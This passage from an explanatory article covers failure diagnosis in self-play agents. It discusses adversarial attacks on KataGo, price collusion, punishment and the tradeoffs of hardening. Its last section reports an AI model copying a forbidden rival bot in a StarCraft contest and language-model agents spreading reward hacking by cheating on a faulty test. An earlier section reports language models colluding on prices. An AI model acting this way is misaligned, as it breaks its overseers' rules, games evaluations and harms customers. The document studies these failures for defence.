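Wu gave a similar account in March 2026, telling Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples the developers added by hand. But Wu still considered the underlying problem unsolved. Rings can differ in size, liberties, the spaces they enclose and how they interact with several other groups, so there are far too many combinations to cover with examples.

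The KataGo project has since changed its type of network. It released its first official version with support for transformers in July 2026 and began switching its self-play to them in late August. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they measure the new networks' strength but not their ability to resist an attacker.

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates don't apply directly to the current networks. Their transformer was trained with much less compute and had no special training on rings. The new networks could be more robust because of their design, their strength or the added examples, but the only way to know is to train new attackers against them.

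### Testing a repair

KataGo's first repair looked successful because the original attacker stopped winning. A fair test lets the attacker adapt as well:

1. **Retrain the old attacker after every repair.** This is often the cheapest attack, since it begins with a method that nearly works. Against the repaired KataGo networks, it took as little as 211 GPU-days.
2. **Start some attackers afresh.** Retrained attackers tend to keep their old method. The gift attack came from a version saved before the attacker had learned about rings.
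3. **Test several search budgets.** The outside attackers won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but 4% and 5% at 4,096, so either setting alone would be misleading. The test should also include more search than the attacker trained against, because some attacks carry over and others don't. The ninth-round attacker trained against at most 512 visits but won 42% of games at 65,536.
4. **Report the compute.** A useful report gives the attacker's total cost, the cost of the latest retraining, and the cost of both the target and its defence.
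5. **Play the repaired agent against the old one.** This shows how much ordinary skill the repair has cost.

The number of games matters too. If an attacker wins none of 200 games, its true win rate could still be about 1.5%, which may be too high if one failure would be serious.

It is harder to decide when a failing attacker has had enough training. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a method that worked even at high search. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, which made those versions of KataGo look safe, but the ninth attacker later beat all three versions.

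Because training attackers takes so much compute, it makes sense to look for bad positions first. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an attacker, for situations that an agent handles badly. It keeps a varied collection of these situations, which could also make KataGo's defensive training more varied. But a situation found this way is a threat only if an opponent can bring it about in a real game, so the worst ones make good starting points for training an attacker.

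The developer should set the passing standard before the test, based on who might attack the agent and what resources they would have. For a Go program that people use for practice, it may be enough that finding an attack takes thousands of GPU-days. That standard would be too weak if people can learn the attack once it is found, as they could with the ring attack, because only one attacker has to do the training and everyone else can copy the method from its games.

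## Choosing a diagnosis and seeing what it leaves out

A collapsed agent often fits more than one diagnosis, and a repair aimed at the wrong cause can make the agent worse. The first step is to rule out implementation faults like the ones Singh found, since they can produce almost any symptom. The next is to establish who the agent will play with or against after training, and whether those players gain when it loses. In a two-player zero-sum game they always do, so the two cooperation rows below don't apply.

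| Symptom | Distinguishing test and result | Diagnosis | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loses to its past checkpoints | Train it against an old checkpoint and its current opponent together. It learns to beat both | Training (forgetting) | Play some training games against past copies |
| The agent loses to its past checkpoints | Same test. It gets worse against one whenever it improves against the other | Training (cycling) | Start with a high entropy weight, then lower it and the learning rate together |
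| The agent keeps missing a winning reply | Train a fresh learner against the same frozen opponent. It finds the reply | Training (lost exploration) | Raise the entropy weight |
| The agent does well with familiar partners only | Pair agents from separate runs. Their scores drop sharply | Cooperation (private convention) | Train with varied partners |
| Every pairing earns less than the players could earn together | Retrain the agent with a frozen partner that reciprocates. It learns to cooperate | Cooperation (social dilemma) | Use opponent shaping, or summed rewards if one designer controls every agent |
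| A strong agent loses to one strange opponent | Match that opponent with weaker players. It loses to them | Security | Train against varied attackers, then train new attackers |

If several tests come out positive, it makes sense to start with the fault that hurts the agent's results most in the games it will actually play, then rerun every test after fixing it.

### One agent, three repairs

A hypothetical agent repeatedly divides ten coins with a partner, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each player asks for half or for most of the coins, and disagreements destroy some of them. The agent's payoff comes first.

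| | Other asks for half | Other asks for most |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for half | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Agent asks for most | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Asking for half always costs a player 2 coins and gives the other player 4. After self-play, the agent asks for half in 10% of rounds, at random, whatever its partner did before. Suppose the tests give these results:

- **With a copy of itself:** 3.2 coins a round each, although 5 each was possible.
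- **With agents from other seeds:** also 3.2 each.
- **Against its first checkpoint, which tosses a coin:** 4.8 for the agent and 2.4 for the checkpoint.
- **Policy entropy:** 0.47 bits, down from 1 bit at the start.
- **Against a trained exploiter, which always asks for most:** 2.8 for the agent and 3.4 for the exploiter.

A researcher who suspects a training fault would notice the fall in entropy and raise the entropy weight. Because asking for most is worth 2 coins more, regularised self-play comes to rest where the probability of asking for half is

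$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2/\alpha}}$$

An entropy weight $\alpha$ of about 0.91 reproduces the agent's 10%, and doubling the weight raises that figure to 25%. A researcher who suspects a security fault would train the agent against the exploiter until the exploiter gained nothing, which would remove the fair offers altogether. A researcher who suspects a cooperation fault would focus on the missing 1.8 coins and try Advantage Alignment, which might produce tit-for-tat.

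| Repair | When the agent asks for half | With a copy | Against constant greed | Greedy opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% of rounds | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Training | 25% of rounds | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Security | Never | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cooperation | After the other player does | 5.0 | 3.0 after the first round | 3.0 after the first round |

The first repair makes fair offers more common, the second eliminates them, and the third makes them depend on the partner. The reciprocation test supports the third. With a frozen tit-for-tat partner, a fair offer costs 2 coins now and returns 4 in the next round, or 3.6 after discounting. If the agent learns to split evenly with that partner, its learning works, but its usual partners give it no reason to be fair.

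The choice depends on the measured results. The security repair would be more urgent if the exploiter had found a strategy that reduced the agent's payoff to almost nothing and the agent was going to face unfamiliar opponents.

### Where sound learning is not enough

The example also shows the first gap in the training diagnosis. Gradually lowering the entropy weight, which worked in Stratego and Generals.io, would smoothly lead these two agents to always ask for most. That is a Nash equilibrium, but each agent earns 3 coins instead of 5.

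The second gap appears in games with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, show that adding a third player can remove the guarantee that equilibrium gives in two-player zero-sum games, even if the game is still zero-sum.

In the example, players B and C each choose whether to attack A or each other. A successful attack takes an amount $\beta$ from its target. If B and C attack each other, the attacks cancel. Player A can relax or defend. Defending blocks every attack and carries no penalty.

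B and C attacking each other while A relaxes is an equilibrium. If B alone switched to attacking A, it would take $\beta$ from A but lose $\beta$ to C. A has nothing to gain from defending, because nobody is attacking it. A's policy is a best response to the original B and C, but if two newcomers replace them and both attack A, A loses $2\beta$.

There is an exception for games that come close to meeting two conditions. The game must split into separate two-player games, one for each pair, in which the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. An equilibrium of the whole game must also be an equilibrium within each pair. If $n$ players learn by a method such as CFR, which drives average regret to zero, the resulting policy can lose at most

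$$(n-1)\gamma + 2\delta$$

when newcomers replace the other players. Here $\delta$ is the largest error from treating the game as a set of pairs, and $\gamma$ is the most a player could gain by changing its policy within one pair. The attack game splits perfectly, so $\delta = 0$, but $\gamma = \beta$. With three players the bound is $2\beta$, exactly what A lost.

MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker. Around the strategies that a version of CFR learned, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, which bounds the loss at about 0.026 a hand. The bounds were on average 2.5 times the worst losses they measured. Both $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a game in which self-play agents are known to fail with unfamiliar partners. The poker figures help to explain why self-play has beaten professionals at multiplayer poker, but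 they cover only opponents that learned by the same method, so they don't guarantee safety against others.

Defenders of the training diagnosis have a good answer to the first gap. Weis and colleagues got ordinary independent learners to cooperate by changing only their training partners, so a change to training can sometimes solve a social dilemma. The defenders' answer to the second gap is weaker, because most large games for three or more players are too big for anyone to check whether the exception applies.

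### When cooperation hurts people outside the game

The cooperation diagnosis is based on the players' payoffs, but some games also affect other people. Two sellers who keep undercutting each other are defecting in a social dilemma, but their customers benefit and would pay more if the sellers learned to cooperate.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learning agents set prices in a simulated market. Each agent could see both prices from the previous period. The researchers measured collusion as

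$$\Delta = \frac{P - P_N}{P_M - P_N}$$

where $P$ is the average profit, $P_N$ is the profit when the sellers compete and $P_M$ is the profit when they act as a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%. The agents had no way to communicate except through their prices. They learned to punish a price cut with low prices for a while, then gradually returned to high ones. When the researchers made the agents care much less about the future, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for most of that.

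These agents would pass nearly every test in the decision table, and the harm they do can be seen only by measuring what customers pay. Together they earn close to the most they could, and neither could usually gain more than about 0.5% by changing its own pricing. A trained exploiter that replaced one of them would therefore gain almost nothing.

Those agents took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models can reach high prices much faster. They told each model to maximise long-term profit, without suggesting collusion. The latest version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2. To look for a cause, the researchers rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with reasoning about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices.

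How a seller sets up the model also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheaper of two identical products wins every customer. Among standard learning algorithms, 25 of 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. Language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a price every period. But competition pushed prices down when the models saw only summaries and updated a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods.

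Defenders of cooperative training can reply that collusion is fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Price rise |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
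| A patient model and a Q-learning agent that is still learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Many differences between sellers weakened collusion, but a difference in model size didn't, and groups of three sellers raised prices more than pairs did. Fish and colleagues also report high prices when firms use different pricing algorithms, so variety is not a dependable safeguard. A better reply is that the designer left out the effect on customers. Adding their losses to the reward, or at least to the evaluation, would fix that without abandoning cooperation.

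### Opponents that ignore punishment

Cooperation that depends on punishment has another weakness. It works on opponents that change their behaviour when punished, and some don't.

In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) trained teams of six agents to share a resource fairly. In each of 100 steps, every agent either claims one unit of the resource or yields. If only one agent claims it, that agent gets the whole unit. If several claim it, a fraction $c$ goes to waste and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, the agent with the least receives it.

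When one defector claims the unit, a cooperator can contest the claim. This cuts the defector's payoff from 1 to $(1-c)/2$ and gives the cooperator $(1-c)/2$ as well. Savcı trained the cooperators against a growing pool of defectors, then froze them and tested them separately against a new defector that learned to exploit them and a committed defector that claimed at every step no matter what.

The table gives the defector's share relative to a fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means that a lone defector took everything.

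| Fraction wasted in a contest ($c$) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained defector | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Committed defector | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

By these scores, at $c = 0.9$ a trained defector took about 20% of what the group received and a committed one took about 66%. The trained defector had learned to hold back until the last quarter of the game, when little time remained for punishment. The committed defector kept claiming, and a cooperator earned only 0.05 from each contest, so the cooperators had little reason to keep punishing it. Savcı therefore describes the protection as deterrence rather than immunity.

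The gap also shows that the trained defector had missed a better strategy. Reinforcement learning may have steered it away from constant claiming because of the early punishment. Testing with a few scripts that stick to one strategy even when punished would catch this and takes little effort.

Defenders of deterrence can argue that many real opponents adapt. They can also point out that the cooperators wasted almost nothing when nobody defected, which is a strong point because complete protection required a large sacrifice in this game. But a designer who knows that a committed agent does better has good reason to deploy one.

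### What hardening gives up

In the same experiment, an existing method called SOTO learned to claim at every step, so no defector could take more than a fair share. But at $c = 0.9$ this wasted 90% of the resource, even with no defector present. Judged by exploitability alone, SOTO was the best of the learned methods.

Hardening can also make an agent a poor partner. In the matching game with four meeting points, suppose a designer prepares an agent for a partner that is trying to avoid it. The safest policy is to pick a point at random, which guarantees an average of 0.25. But the agent then earns 0.25 with a willing partner too, whereas a shared convention would earn 1. MacQueen's thesis, *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), makes the general point that "paranoid" agents, which assume that everyone else wants to hurt them, learn robust strategies but probably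 not the best ones. Even in zero-sum Go, nine rounds of defence left KataGo weaker in ordinary play.

A third cost is the profit an agent could have made from weak opponents. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a way to control this tradeoff, the restricted Nash response. It starts with a model $\sigma$ of how the opponent plays, perhaps from records of past games. The agent then prepares for a game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise do whatever hurts most. The agent can't tell which case it faces, so it chooses the policy $x$ that maximises

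$$p\,u(x,\sigma) + (1-p)\min_y u(x,y)$$

where $u$ is the agent's average return and $y$ is the free opponent's policy. With $p = 0$ the result is an equilibrium policy, and with $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model.

Suppose the model predicts that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. Working through the formula gives three policies.

| Probability $p$ | Agent's policy | Earns if the model is right | Worst possible average |
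|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | One third each | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.67 | -0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | -1 |

The middle policy earns two-thirds of the maximum while risking only a third of the possible loss. A cruder compromise is to play the equilibrium policy in two-thirds of games and paper in the rest. It has the same worst case, -0.33, but earns only 0.33 against rock. The restricted response does better because it drops scissors, the one move that loses to rock, and still plays rock often enough to win some games against an opponent who switches to scissors.

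Advocates of full hardening can answer that the model might be wrong, or that an opponent might play rock for a while to set a trap. If the stakes are high and strangers can keep trying to beat the agent, a guarantee may be worth more than the extra winnings. The committed defector in Savcı's study also supports them, because a worst-case test found a weakness that looking at learned behaviour had missed. For an agent that mostly meets weak or friendly players, the guarantee isn't worth the winnings it gives up.

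### Agents that break the rules

All three diagnoses take the rules of the game as fixed. An agent that can use a computer may have other options.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, was competing in StarSkirmish, a contest in which models write programs to play StarCraft. After losing to strong opponents, it downloaded Stardust, a top-rated program by a human developer, and used it in place of its own. Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* reports that the contest allowed practice against established programs but forbade the models to read their code. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored the model's earlier code, and La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reports that it then beat high-level opponents. If nobody had noticed the copying, a higher win rate and a stronger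 defence against exploiters would have looked like progress in training.

Rule-breaking can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems with one faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In experiments with 20,111 agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when a reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat cheated themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

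The results varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheats in the networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. One of the models that copied cheats most readily cheated in only 7% of cases when it worked alone, so tests of single agents would have missed most of the problem.

Defenders of any of the three diagnoses can treat a forbidden move as a move the designer left out of the game. A fuller model of the game would include downloading a rival's program, along with the chance of getting caught and the penalty. That works for cheats someone has thought of. To catch other cheats, the designer also has to check how the agent got its results, including which files it opened and what code it ran.
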